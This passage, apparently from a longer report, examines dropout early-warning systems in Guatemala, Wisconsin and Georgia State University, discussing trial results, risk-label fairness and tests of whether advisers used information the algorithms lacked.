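The list gave each pupil's name and identification number, and the trainers warned staff not to stigmatise the children on it. The list didn't prescribe an action for any particular child, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate like Wake County's. A principal might follow the list by speaking to a pupil's parents, helping with a scholarship form, or watching the pupil more closely.

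### Being assigned the programme and taking part in it

By April 2019, dropout had fallen by 1.3 percentage points more in the schools assigned to ENTRE than in the control schools, or about 4% of the usual dropout rate. The fall was 1.5 points in the training group, 1.1 in the list group and 1.3 in the reminder group, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The random draw had left the ENTRE schools with somewhat worse prospects, an average predicted risk of 36% against 34% in the control schools. Haimovich and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each school with itself a year earlier:

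effect = change in dropout in ENTRE schools − change in dropout in control schools

They also adjusted for pupils' age, sex and predicted risk. Without these adjustments, the estimate is similar, at 1.0 point, but far too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They found no difference when they ran the same comparison on the year before the programme began, so the two sets of schools are unlikely to have already been on different trends.

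The 1.3 points are the effect of being assigned the programme, which researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. Each school is counted in the group it was drawn into, whether or not it took part. A ministry deciding whether to offer the programme elsewhere needs this number, because some schools will always miss the training, but a principal deciding whether to attend needs the effect of taking part.

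Only about 81% of the ENTRE schools reported receiving the guide, which the researchers used as a sign that staff had attended the training. In the control group, 32% of schools also reported receiving it, either because staff had attended a session or because the school got the materials later. The draw therefore changed participation in only about half of the schools (81 − 32 = 49 points). If the programme works only through participation, its whole effect must come from those schools.

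Dividing the effect by their share, as Dougherty and colleagues did with the jumps at Wake County's cutoff, gives 1.3 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.7 points. Haimovich and colleagues get 3.1 points from the somewhat smaller set of schools that answered the question about the guide, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5 to more than 5.5 points. The estimate applies to schools that took part because the draw assigned them to the programme. Economists call these schools "compliers", but the term does not refer to following a recommendation.

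The 3-point estimate also depends on principals' memories. If some control schools reported a guide they never had, the true difference in participation was larger and the effect of taking part was smaller. At the extreme, if no control school had the guide, the effect would be 1.3 ÷ 0.81, or 1.6 points. Some principals' answers were almost certainly wrong, because 11% of control schools also reported receiving a list of pupils at risk, although the ministry had produced none for them.

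### What the list added

Of the schools that should have had a list, 62% in the list group and 65% in the reminder group reported receiving one. Some staff had missed their session, and others had received an incomplete envelope or one meant for another school. Trainers also reported problems delivering both the guide and the list. A later project, described in a 2023 presentation from RTI, a research organisation, aimed to help the ministry put an app on teachers' devices that would simplify data collection and display information clearly.

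These percentages measure only whether schools received the list, and a principal could receive it without reading it or showing it to the sixth-grade teacher. In the training group, 25% of schools also reported receiving a list, although they would have received another school's list or been mistaken. If a third or more of the schools in the list group never saw their list, the group's average would understate any benefit to the schools that did.

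The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect of the list, even with 1,000 schools in each group. The published margins of error imply that the list could have reduced dropout by about another 0.6 percentage points, or increased it by more than a point. Even a very small reduction would have justified the cost. The whole programme cost $2.91 per pupil, about 92% of which was for training. To match the training's value for money, the list and reminders together needed to reduce dropout by only about a tenth of a point, far less than the trial could detect.

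Still, the results count against the idea that schools mainly lacked names. If staff had been able to recognise only one future dropout in twenty, the list should have greatly improved how well they directed their help. Yet the training group did about as well without it. Haimovich and colleagues estimate that training alone reduced dropout by 3.2 points among pupils with the highest predicted risk and did nothing for those with the lowest. These figures are the two ends of a straight line fitted to all the pupils, and few pupils were at either end.

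Teachers may have already known which pupils were struggling. Schools in the trial averaged about 19 sixth graders, and in many small rural schools the principal was also their teacher. Much of what the guide recommended, such as explaining what people earn after secondary school, can also be done with a whole class, without knowing who is at risk. Such a talk would mainly help pupils at high risk, since the others were going to continue anyway. A list should matter more when help is scarce and someone has to choose who gets it. Mentoring might be such a case, and IPA's *Evaluating a School Mentorship Program in Guatemala to Reduce Dropout Rates* describes a trial of it among sixth graders.

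Schools also can't tell from a list of names why a pupil is likely to leave. A girl whose parents can't pay for secondary school needs a scholarship form and a boy who is failing mathematics needs lessons, but the list would show only their names. Adelman and Haimovich Paz, in *Who will drop out of school?*, call for research on why pupils drop out, as well as on which pupils will.

The focus groups offer some support for the idea that knowing how to help matters. About four months after the training, the researchers held 12 discussions with 63 teachers and principals and 34 trainers. Participants praised the guide more than any other part of the programme. Staff said they had directed more effort to pupils at risk whether or not their school was due to get a list. Principals in the reminder group found the messages too frequent and confusing. Staff who taught several grades in one room said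 they had no time for ENTRE.

Principals' questionnaire answers were broadly consistent with these findings. Two months after the training, principals in ENTRE schools reported giving much more targeted support than those in control schools, and they gave dropout a higher priority among their tasks. Both differences were smaller by the next school year but still present. But only 34% of schools answered the earlier questionnaire, and principals who had just received a letter from the minister may have reported what they thought the ministry wanted to hear.

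The letter makes it harder to attribute the effect to the guide itself. Schools that attended the training received instruction, a reason to give dropout more priority and an appeal from the minister all at once, and any of these could have produced the effect. No group received the list alone, so the trial can't show whether a prediction helps staff who haven't been trained to act on it. The same question arises with the dropout risk labels that Wisconsin gives its schools.

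### Boys, girls and small schools

The three versions of the programme had similar average effects but differed in whom they helped. The table shows the estimated fall in dropout, in percentage points.

| Pupils | Training | Training and list | Training, list and reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Boys | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Girls | rise of 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Larger schools | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
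| Smaller schools | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Training alone helped boys but not girls. In each of the two groups that received the list, the estimated effects were equal for boys and girls, though none of these four estimates is individually distinguishable from zero statistically.

Haimovich and colleagues suggest that the list corrected a mistaken belief among staff that boys were more likely to drop out. Before the programme, boys were 13% less likely than girls to drop out, yet staff marked them as at risk 50% more often and as needing support 46% more often. Staff who followed their own judgment would therefore have given too much of their attention to boys. A list based on records would have included girls they had overlooked.

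If this is right, it is also the best evidence that schools used the lists. If staff had ignored them, boys and girls should have fared the same in schools with lists as in schools without them. The average effect could then be near zero even though staff changed their behaviour, because the lists led them to shift help from some pupils to others without keeping more pupils in school overall.

Some of the improvement in equality appears to have come from boys benefiting less. Their estimated benefit was about two points smaller with the list than without it, while girls' was about one and a half points larger. One would expect this if teachers had a fixed amount of time and gave more of it to girls.

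The list also didn't close the gap in dropout. If 38% of girls and 33% of boys would leave without the programme, figures that match the 13% difference, training alone would widen the gap from 5 points to 8.5, because only boys would benefit. Adding the list would keep it at 5, because both rates would fall equally. The trial can't show whether this amounts to equality of opportunity, because it recorded who stayed in school but not whom staff had helped.

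The finding about boys and girls needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Sex was one of several ways the pupils were divided, and such comparisons sometimes produce striking patterns by chance. Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez registered the trial publicly almost a year after it began. Their entry, *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention* (2019), lists many outcomes but doesn't mention comparing boys with girls. Haimovich and colleagues call the result suggestive.

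The difference by school size is easier to explain, and the list barely changed it. Across all three versions, dropout fell by 2 points in schools above the median size and by a statistically insignificant half a point in the rest. Larger schools tend to have more secondary schools nearby, and their staff probably have less time for each child, so directing help to the right pupils matters more there. Staff in the smallest schools often teach several grades at once, and knowing which pupils are at risk doesn't give them more time to help.

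The trial left out many of the pupils with the poorest access to secondary education. It covered only the 30% of municipalities with the most secondary schools per pupil, and excluded the smallest 15% of schools there. Guatemala's poorest departments have one secondary school for every 400 to 500 young people of secondary-school age, compared with about one for every 100 in better-off departments. The restriction was sensible because ENTRE works by persuading pupils to continue, which is of little use to a child with no school to go to. But if the ministry extended ENTRE only to places like those in the trial, the gap between well-served and badly served areas would probably widen, however accurate the lists were.

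## Wisconsin: dropout risk labels and what school staff knew about them

For about a decade, until October 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction gave schools a coloured label showing each middle-school pupil's risk of not finishing high school on time. The labels distinguished higher-risk pupils from lower-risk ones fairly well, but researchers could not establish that a "high risk" label helped anyone graduate. Many staff did not know that the labels depended partly on race and family income.

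About 90% of Wisconsin's pupils graduate from high school within four years, one of the highest rates in the country, but the gaps between racial and ethnic groups are among the widest. In 2022, 94% of white pupils graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black pupils. In 2011 the state education department asked for $20 million to give directly to struggling districts, but the governor dropped that money as part of nearly $800 million in cuts to school funding. The department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) the next year. Like Guatemala's list, DEWS identified pupils at risk but came with no money to help them.

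### From score to coloured label

DEWS gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100, which estimated their chance of graduating on time. When Knowles (2015) described the system in *Of Needles and Haystacks*, it covered more than 225,000 pupils in grades six to nine. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent year groups with known graduation results. The models combined many decision trees, so they were harder to inspect than Guatemala's linear regressions.

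*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists the models' more than 40 inputs. They included the pupil's race, sex, disability, English skills, test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school and eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches, which depends on family income. The models also used facts about the pupil's year group, such as its size and the share of pupils who were not white.

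The label depended on the score, a margin of error and a threshold of 78.5:

- red (high risk) if score + margin < 78.5
- green (low risk) if score − margin > 78.5
- yellow (moderate risk) otherwise

The department chose a threshold of 78.5 early on to balance the numbers in each category, and schools could set their own. The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so a pupil who scored 75 was labelled red, one who scored 77 yellow, and one who scored 82 green. About 11% of pupils were labelled red and 6% yellow.

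Schools received the labels through an online portal twice a year, first in a preliminary version at the start of the school year and then in a final one when the previous year's records were complete. The main users were high-school counsellors, who used the labels to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with pupils labelled red but didn't require it, and each school chose what help to offer.

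### What staff knew about the score

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published Todd Feathers's investigation of DEWS in April 2023. It interviewed pupils and officials, analysed ten years of data and informally surveyed the state's more than 400 districts. Of the 80 that responded, 38% said they used the predictions. The Markup's summary, which Route Fifty republished as *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, reports that principals, superintendents and other users had little training in how DEWS produced its predictions. Sara Croney, who ran the Maple School District, complained that schools got the data but had to work out for themselves what it meant.

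The department did offer training sessions throughout the state and a range of written guidance, according to *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016). Croney's complaint may therefore mean that the training reached too few people or explained too little.

According to The Markup, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide to using the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) never mentioned that race, sex and lunch status were key inputs. *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department's help page for the portal, lists attendance, suspensions, moves and test scores, but refers to "a combination of student demographic attributes" without saying which ones.

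Staff need to know what a score contains to judge when to override it. If a counsellor moves a pupil with a yellow label up the list because the family is poor, and the score already includes lunch status, she has counted poverty twice. She could unintentionally do the same with race if she expects less of Black pupils. The portal may have made double counting harder to notice, because it showed separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, moves and test results but none for demographics.

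Knowing the inputs can also change whether staff want to use the tool. Staff in Cudahy, a suburb of Milwaukee, first told The Markup that they hadn't known about the predictions but their counsellors were excited about them. The district's superintendent later read the findings and wrote that they had changed her perspective.

Some schools used the labels for purposes other than preventing dropout. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A score trained to predict late graduation is a poor predictor of violence, and a pupil could have been placed in the programme partly because of race or family income.

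### Labels and low expectations

In *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (PBS Wisconsin, 2023), Feathers said the danger is greatest for new ninth graders, because no adult at the school knows them yet and a risk label may be the first thing a counsellor learns about them. Pupils interviewed by The Markup called the labels stigmatising and discouraging. But Feathers said none of them had known the system existed, so they were describing how such a label would feel, not how one had affected them.

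Two Black pupils at Cudahy High School, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, later wrote about their reactions. In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, Townsend (2023) recalls that her counsellor wouldn't recommend her for Advanced Placement courses because she had struggled in earlier classes. Newton and her parents encouraged her to enrol anyway, and she took two and enjoyed them. Her district had said it didn't use DEWS, so the label probably played no part in the counsellor's advice. Her story shows how much a counsellor's low expectations can matter. A red label could reinforce such expectations, though nobody has measured whether it did.

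### What counts as a wrong label

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time, and that it was wrong more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones. When it predicted that a pupil would graduate, it was right 97% of the time. Feathers explained that the department had accepted many false alarms to miss fewer dropouts.

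Perdomo and colleagues found similar numbers but judged the system accurate. They studied about 215,000 pupils with eighth-grade scores and known graduation results. Nearly 97% of green pupils graduated on time, as did 83% of yellow pupils and fewer than 70% of red ones. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, meaning a randomly chosen graduate had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate 80% of the time.

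The disagreement is about what a red label means. A pupil with a score of 75 gets one despite having a predicted 75% chance of graduating. Pupils labelled red have about three times the average risk of dropping out, so a counsellor could use the label to decide whom to check on first. But most of them graduate, and staff with little training could easily have taken red to mean "will drop out".

Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, and white pupils' chances the most. Among white pupils with scores of about 35, 80% went on to graduate, the same share as among other pupils with scores of about 60. Both scores are red, but a counsellor working upwards from the lowest score would reach the white pupils first, even though the two groups were equally at risk.

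This seems to conflict with The Markup's finding, since it means that white pupils graduated more often than others with the same score. Both can be true if The Markup's error rate is the share of graduates who had received a red label. The graduation rates in the table are Wisconsin's for 2022, and the other numbers are invented.

| | White pupils | Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
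| Graduate on time | 940 | 710 |
| Get a red label | 60 | 400 |
| Get a red label but graduate | 45 | 240 |
| Share of red labels that are wrong | 75% | 60% |
| Share of graduates wrongly labelled red | 5% | 34% |

Here a red label is wrong more often when given to a white pupil, but among pupils who graduate, Black pupils are about seven times as likely as white pupils to have had one. The table's last two rows test sufficiency and one half of separation, and they show disparities in opposite directions.

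### The state's reply and the end of the labels

The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the analysis was racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she told The Markup, adding that the education system was systemically racist and that this was why the department needed tools like DEWS. She also said that The Markup had fundamentally misunderstood the system, but didn't explain how. According to The Markup, the department had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

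Swetz agreed that the words used to label pupils were a concern, but defended the label as a way of getting help to the pupils who needed it most. That defence depends on whether those pupils then got help, and the system's legality may too. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) quotes civil rights lawyers who point out that American law allows a government to use race only when its use is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout could be such an interest, but the argument is weaker if the labels don't prevent it.

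On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed DEWS from the portal, along with a similar system that predicted readiness for college and work. In a letter to district administrators, the department called this a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs, and told districts to rely on local data. In August 2026 the department still described the future of both systems on its website as under evaluation.

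### The effect of a red label on graduation

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by using regression discontinuity, the method applied to Wake County's algebra cutoff. They compared pupils who had just qualified for a red label with pupils who had narrowly missed it and received a yellow one. Scores didn't bunch at the threshold, and pupils on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds. The researchers included only districts that had logged on to the portal at least once a year.

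| Pupils near the threshold | Estimated effect of red instead of yellow | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Girls | −0.1 points | −10 to 10 |
| Not white | 1.8 points | −7 to 10.7 |
| Eligible for free or cheaper lunch | 2.8 points | −5 to 10.6 |

An increase of nearly 5 points would be large for a coloured label, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, because only 1,888 of the 215,000 pupils were close enough to the threshold to compare. Doubling the width of the band around the threshold reduced the estimate to 2.4 points. The estimated effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

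The Markup reported that these results showed DEWS had no effect, which goes too far. The study did not establish an effect, but a useful one remains possible. The results also make a large average harm from red labels unlikely near the threshold, which is some evidence against the worry about low expectations. That evidence is weaker for pupils who weren't white, the group The Markup was most concerned about, because the interval for them includes a loss of 7 points. If yellow labels lowered expectations as much as red ones, the comparison would not detect the harm.

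The estimates for pupils who weren't white and for those from poorer families are both below the overall figure, but the intervals are much too wide to conclude that red labels helped white and better-off pupils more. Such a difference would have widened the gaps the system was meant to close.

Perdomo and colleagues also tried a different test. The models changed slightly each year, so similar pupils in different years could get different scores. If the scores had influenced what happened to pupils, adding them to a new model that already had all the other inputs should have improved its predictions of who graduated. Adding them made practically no difference. The researchers give this test less weight because the yearly changes may have been too small or not random enough to reveal an effect.

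### Targeting schools instead of pupils

Even if help is effective, a state may not need individual scores to decide who gets it. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about pupils' schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and took the 11% each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS labelled red. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school and district model's group.

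The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that this wouldn't produce more graduates. Say a form of help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the pupil is already almost certain to graduate. Giving it to 1,000 pupils selected by either model would produce about 50 extra graduates. The full model's extra accuracy would matter only if the simpler model often selected pupils who would graduate anyway, and it rarely did.

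The comparison depends on the assumption that help works equally well in both groups. The pupils the school and district model picked had better attendance and higher test scores, so they were probably closer to graduating and might respond more to modest help. Intensive mentoring might instead help the pupils at greatest risk most, which would favour using individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues had no data on particular forms of help, so they could not settle this.

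Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of pupils in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not in the simpler model's high-risk group. Their schools have fewer pupils at risk, so counsellors may have more time for them. The approach suits Wisconsin because its districts are highly segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work in a place like New York City.

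Under this approach no pupil needs a label, and a school can use the money for smaller classes that benefit everyone. Individual counsellors would have fewer chances to follow a prediction for some pupils and ignore it for others. But the model would still use race, through the racial make-up of schools and districts.

### Ignored labels or ineffective help

If the true effect of a red label was small, staff may not have acted on it, or they may have acted without much success. The effect at the threshold combines the two:

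effect of a red label = increase in the share of pupils helped × effect of the help

If red labels raised the share of pupils who got help by 50 percentage points, and the help raised their chance of graduating by 2 points, the labels would raise the graduation rate by 1 point. The effect would be the same if the labels raised the share helped by only 5 points but the help raised the chance of graduating by 20.

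There is good evidence that many schools did little with the labels. Clune and Knowles cite an unpublished survey of middle-school principals, which found that DEWS was less closely linked to help for pupils than it could have been, and add that the department could do little to make schools act. About two-thirds of districts logged on to the portal each year from 2018 to 2021, according to its records, well above the 38% in The Markup's survey. But one visit was enough to download every score, and the records don't show whether a counsellor ever used the scores.

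Schools in Montana also often seem to leave such data unused. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, studied a voluntary state system that leaves out race and income. In their survey, 48% of participating schools didn't use its data in most of their decisions about preventing dropout, though only 23% of the 154 people contacted replied. Graduation rates did not clearly improve in schools that just adopted the system. They were only 0.8 percentage points higher than expected in schools that uploaded data several times a year, and those schools may have been more determined to prevent dropout.

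Other evidence suggests that the help itself may be weak. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of another early warning system in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, the system had reduced chronic absence and course failure but had no detectable effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with a low grade average. The schools also struggled to put the system into practice, so this trial, too, leaves it unclear whether the help was weak or the schools used the system poorly.

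A third possibility is that counsellors helped red and yellow pupils alike. Their help could then have been common and effective without producing a jump in graduation at the threshold. Counsellors might also have helped the same pupils even without the labels, though Knowles found that schools' own lists of at-risk pupils didn't always match the state's.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need a record of who got help and what kind. In Wake County, researchers could divide the jump in results by the jump in placement because schools recorded who took which course. Perdomo and colleagues had scores, log-ins and graduation results, but no record of tutoring or counselling. In 2016, Clune and Knowles had proposed a dashboard where schools would enter the help given to each pupil. With such records, researchers could have seen whether help increased at the threshold, and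 whether it increased equally for Black and white pupils.

An audit that compares only error rates would give the same result whichever explanation is right. If staff ignored the labels, correcting the errors would not change who gets help. The labels could still do harm if staff saw them and expected less of the pupils, and in the invented example most of that harm would fall on Black graduates. If staff acted on the labels but the help did not work, the errors affected which pupils counsellors spent time on. Fairer scores would then distribute that time more fairly, but few more pupils would graduate until the help improved.

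If a red label led to effective help, such as extra tutoring, pupils who received the label wrongly would benefit, and the group with more false alarms would benefit more. In Racine, however, the same label could have put a pupil in a separate classroom.

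## Georgia State University: advisers' judgment alongside risk alerts

Wisconsin had risk scores but no record of the help pupils received. At Georgia State University, in Atlanta, researchers had detailed logs of what advisers did for students between 2016 and 2020, but not the risk scores the advisers saw. In a randomised trial there, intensive advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, and nearly all of the gain went to Black students. A later analysis of the logs suggests, but can't prove, that advisers used information no algorithm had.

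### The trial

Eleven large American public universities, led by Georgia State, ran the trial, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), from autumn 2016. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation, independently evaluated it. All the students were from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college. First-generation students are less likely to get practical guidance about college from their parents, as Ithaka S+R points out in *Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)*.

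Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the advisers' work in *Discretion in the Loop*. Two of them worked for an institute at Georgia State, so the analysis was not fully independent. Their data covered 1,037 Georgia State students. The trial had assigned 520 to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. Five trained advisers took part, with three working at any one time. Each had about 150 students, half the usual number.

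The advisers could see each student's risk rating in a program called Navigate, but students could not. Georgia State leaves race out of its predictions. The advisers also regularly reviewed each student's degree plan, which lists the courses needed to graduate, and contacted students when an alert or a review revealed a problem. They logged 5,269 meetings. The rating didn't prescribe an action, so, as in Guatemala, nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

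The comparison group also had advisers who used data and contacted students proactively, though less intensively. The trial therefore measured the effect of more attention from trained advisers and can't isolate the effect of the predictions.

### Gains at one university out of eleven

After four years, students with the trained advisers had an average grade of 3.10, against 2.94 for the others, and had earned 91 credits against 85.5. The difference in grades was concentrated in the lower half of the class, according to *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021). Graduation rates did not clearly differ after four years, but they did after six, at 68% against 61%, according to Ithaka S+R's final evaluation, also titled *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (2023). These results cover 964 students and exclude those who proved ineligible or withdrew from the study.

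Across all eleven universities, however, 70% of both groups graduated. In 2019, the University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* reported statistically significant gains at three universities. Rossman and colleagues found that the early gains at Oregon State and Purdue had faded by the fourth year.

Luck could explain Georgia State's result, but it is not the most likely explanation. If the programme had no effect at any of the eleven universities, there would still be about an 18% chance of at least one difference as statistically strong as Georgia State's. But Georgia State carried out the programme most fully, and its students' grades had been higher since the first year.

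Ithaka S+R attributes the other universities' results mainly to how they ran the programme. Nine of the ten gave students more than one adviser. The regular advisers wondered what the new ones were for, and students preferred to see the regular ones. Some universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and at others advisers had to search the data for warnings themselves. At four universities, between a third and a half of the students hadn't met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year. Six universities lost staff, which increased caseloads. All ten stopped the programme after three years, and the pandemic then disrupted advising everywhere.

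Georgia State already had a central advising office, so the trained adviser could be a student's only adviser. Its advisers didn't contact students more often than those elsewhere, and the evaluators credit the quality of its alerts and support services for its results. Schechtman and colleagues add that the university had already cut its caseloads from 700 students per adviser to 300. They doubt a university that buys such software to save on staff would get the same results. Rivedal (2026), in *A Closer Look at How and Why College Advising Works — At Scale*, likewise reports that professional advisers, manageable caseloads and in-person meetings all mattered in advising high-school students in Tennessee.

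### A test for information the algorithm lacks

If the advisers were so important, it may be because they knew things about students that an algorithm could not know. Schechtman and colleagues give the example of a student whose health condition made long walks difficult. The adviser arranged a timetable of classes in nearby buildings, which nobody could have done from the student's test scores.

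They call an adviser's action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

- The action improves the student's results.
- The adviser chose it because of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have.
- That information is the reason it works so well. The timetable would have done less for a student who could walk easily.

Alur and colleagues designed the original test for predictions in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) and applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients to hospital. If a doctor's judgment helps to predict outcomes among patients with the same recorded details, the doctor must be using information that isn't in the records. Whether judges also use such information is a question in research on bail.

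Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test to advisers' actions. Let A be whether an adviser took a particular action, Y the student's later result, and X the facts available to an algorithm. The hypothesis to reject is that A and Y are unrelated once X is held fixed:

A ⊥ Y | X

The test has five steps:

1. Choose one of the 20 actions on the advisers' checklist, such as telling a student to make an appointment, and one result, such as a grade average of at least 3.5 that term.
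2. Pair students in the same term who looked nearly identical when they enrolled, with similar ages, school grades, test scores and family finances. The researchers used 800 pairs to test grades.
3. Count the students for whom action and result match, meaning that they received the action and did well, or didn't receive it and did badly.
4. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two students' actions but not their results. Count the matches again. Repeat this to make 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.
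5. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones. If it is higher than nearly all of them, the action is related to the result in a way that X doesn't explain.

The researchers also looked for real counts that were unusually low, because advisers may direct an action at students in trouble. They then adjusted the results for the number of tests they ran.

Only pairs in which the students differ in both action and result count in the comparison. There were 121 such pairs for being told to make an appointment. The student who was told to do so had the worse result in 76 pairs and the better result in 45. A split at least this uneven in that direction would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

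### The five actions that passed

| Action | Result | Pairs in which the student who received it did better | Pairs in which that student did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing or reviewing the degree plan | Grades | 70 | 41 |
| Recommending a schedule | Enrolled next term | 24 | 8 |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | Grades | 45 | 76 |
| Telling the student to correct a schedule | Grades | 32 | 55 |
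| Warning about progress towards the degree | Grades | 35 | 63 |

These five types of action made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that advisers plausibly used their expertise to target two in three actions.

The estimate is generous because it counts every instance of an action that passed, even the routine ones. It includes all 1,601 schedule recommendations, which advisers made to most students. Without them, the share falls to about half.

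The list of five also depends on which students are included. When the researchers added students whose transfer status was unknown, schedule corrections and warnings about progress no longer passed, and two other actions did. When they left out the students of one adviser who had kept inconsistent records, recommending a schedule no longer passed. Only degree-plan reviews and requests to make an appointment passed both times, and these make up about a third of all actions. Nothing advisers did in the first year had a detectable relation to graduation within four years, though that test used only 100 pairs.

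### What advisers wrote down

Advisers could add comments to their logs, and Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 of these comments. Many contain information that a university database wouldn't hold. One student was at college mainly because of a father who had never been able to go, so the adviser looked for classes that might inspire the student. Another had no permanent home. Advisers also added information missing from the official records, such as credits from another college that hadn't been entered yet.

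Two students wanted to put off a mathematics course. One felt unprepared and planned to take it in the summer, when there would be more time. The adviser noted that this student had already taken two summer classes and agreed to a withdrawal. The other student just wanted a break from mathematics but needed more credits to stay on track, so the adviser pressed that student to take the course. The notes give a good reason for each decision, though an auditor who saw only the records might suspect favouritism. If a risk model had treated the two students alike, an adviser who departed from it for one of them would have been using the prediction competently.

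The notes also help explain why three of the five actions were associated with worse grades. It is more likely that advisers gave this advice to students who were already in difficulty than that the advice did harm. Among 157 notes with a reason for telling a student to make an appointment, low engagement came up 109 times, usually because the student had missed an appointment or never made one.

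The notes offer less support for other actions. All 243 notes that give a reason for recommending a schedule say that the student had asked for one. Students who ask about next term's classes probably already intend to come back, so the link with enrolment may have nothing to do with the adviser's skill. In 81 cases, however, the adviser clearly tailored the schedule to the student. Only six notes give a reason for reviewing a degree plan, the most common action.

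### Why the records can't settle the matter

The test should normally detect expertly targeted advice. If an action helps, and advisers choose it using relevant information that isn't in X, then action and result should be related among students who look alike in the records. The exception is when two effects cancel out exactly. If advisers found the students in most trouble and helped them just enough to match everyone else's results, the test would miss some very good advising. Schechtman and colleagues consider exact cancellation rare, but even partial cancellation would make expertise harder to detect.

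Passing the test does not establish expertise, because the same records can come from an expert adviser or from one who chooses at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove this by constructing two such cases. For example, suppose 800 students look identical in the records and nobody does well without a new timetable.

- The expert adviser learns that 400 of the students have a health problem and gives all of them a new timetable, along with 200 of the others picked at random. All 400 do well, as do 100 of the 200.
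- The other adviser knows nothing about anyone's health and gives a new timetable to 600 students at random. It works for five in six of them, whoever they are, so 500 do well.

In both cases, the records show that 500 of the 600 students with a new timetable did well, and none of the 200 without one did. No analysis of such records can distinguish between the advisers, even with many more students.

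A more practical weakness is that X, the data the researchers counted as available to an algorithm, contains only facts from the time of enrolment, because the test isn't designed for data that change from term to term. But Georgia State's alerts were meant to pick up students who went off course later. Suppose a student fails a course, which sets off an alert. The adviser asks for an appointment, and the student's grades are poor again. This pattern would help the adviser's action pass the test, even though the adviser had only followed the alert. A computer could also count missed appointments. The results therefore don't show that advisers departed from the predictions, or that they knew more than Navigate did.

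Schechtman and colleagues recommend that future trials keep the algorithm's output and record how advisers use it. They also suggest assigning students to advisers at random, which would help separate the adviser's contribution from the tool's.

### Who gained

Schechtman and colleagues give no results by race, sex or income, and do not establish whether advisers' discretion made outcomes more equal. The trial's evaluators did compare groups, and the table shows Ithaka S+R's figures for graduation within six years at Georgia State.

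| Students | Ordinary advising | Intensive advising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 68% | 7 points |
| Black | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Not Black | 68% | 69% | 1 point |

Black students' graduation rate was 13 percentage points below that of other students under ordinary advising, but the gap disappeared under intensive advising. Critics have worried that such tools lead advisers to steer Black students towards easier subjects, but that did not seem to happen here. In spring 2020, 16% of Black students in the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same share as among the other students.

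The evaluators added this comparison only for the four-year report, after learning that the University Innovation Alliance was working on support for Black students. The six-year result comes from the same people. The difference between the two groups' gains is statistically significant, but nobody has reproduced it elsewhere. Across all eleven universities, the estimated gain for Black students was 3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a third of those students were at Georgia State.

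Black students also had more contact with the trained advisers, averaging 23.3 interactions over four years compared with 21.2 for other students. The evaluators suggest that this may partly explain the result, but it can't explain much of it. If the gain were proportional to contact, other students would have gained nearly 14 points instead of 1. The published figures don't show whether the extra contact came from risk alerts or from the advisers' own decisions.

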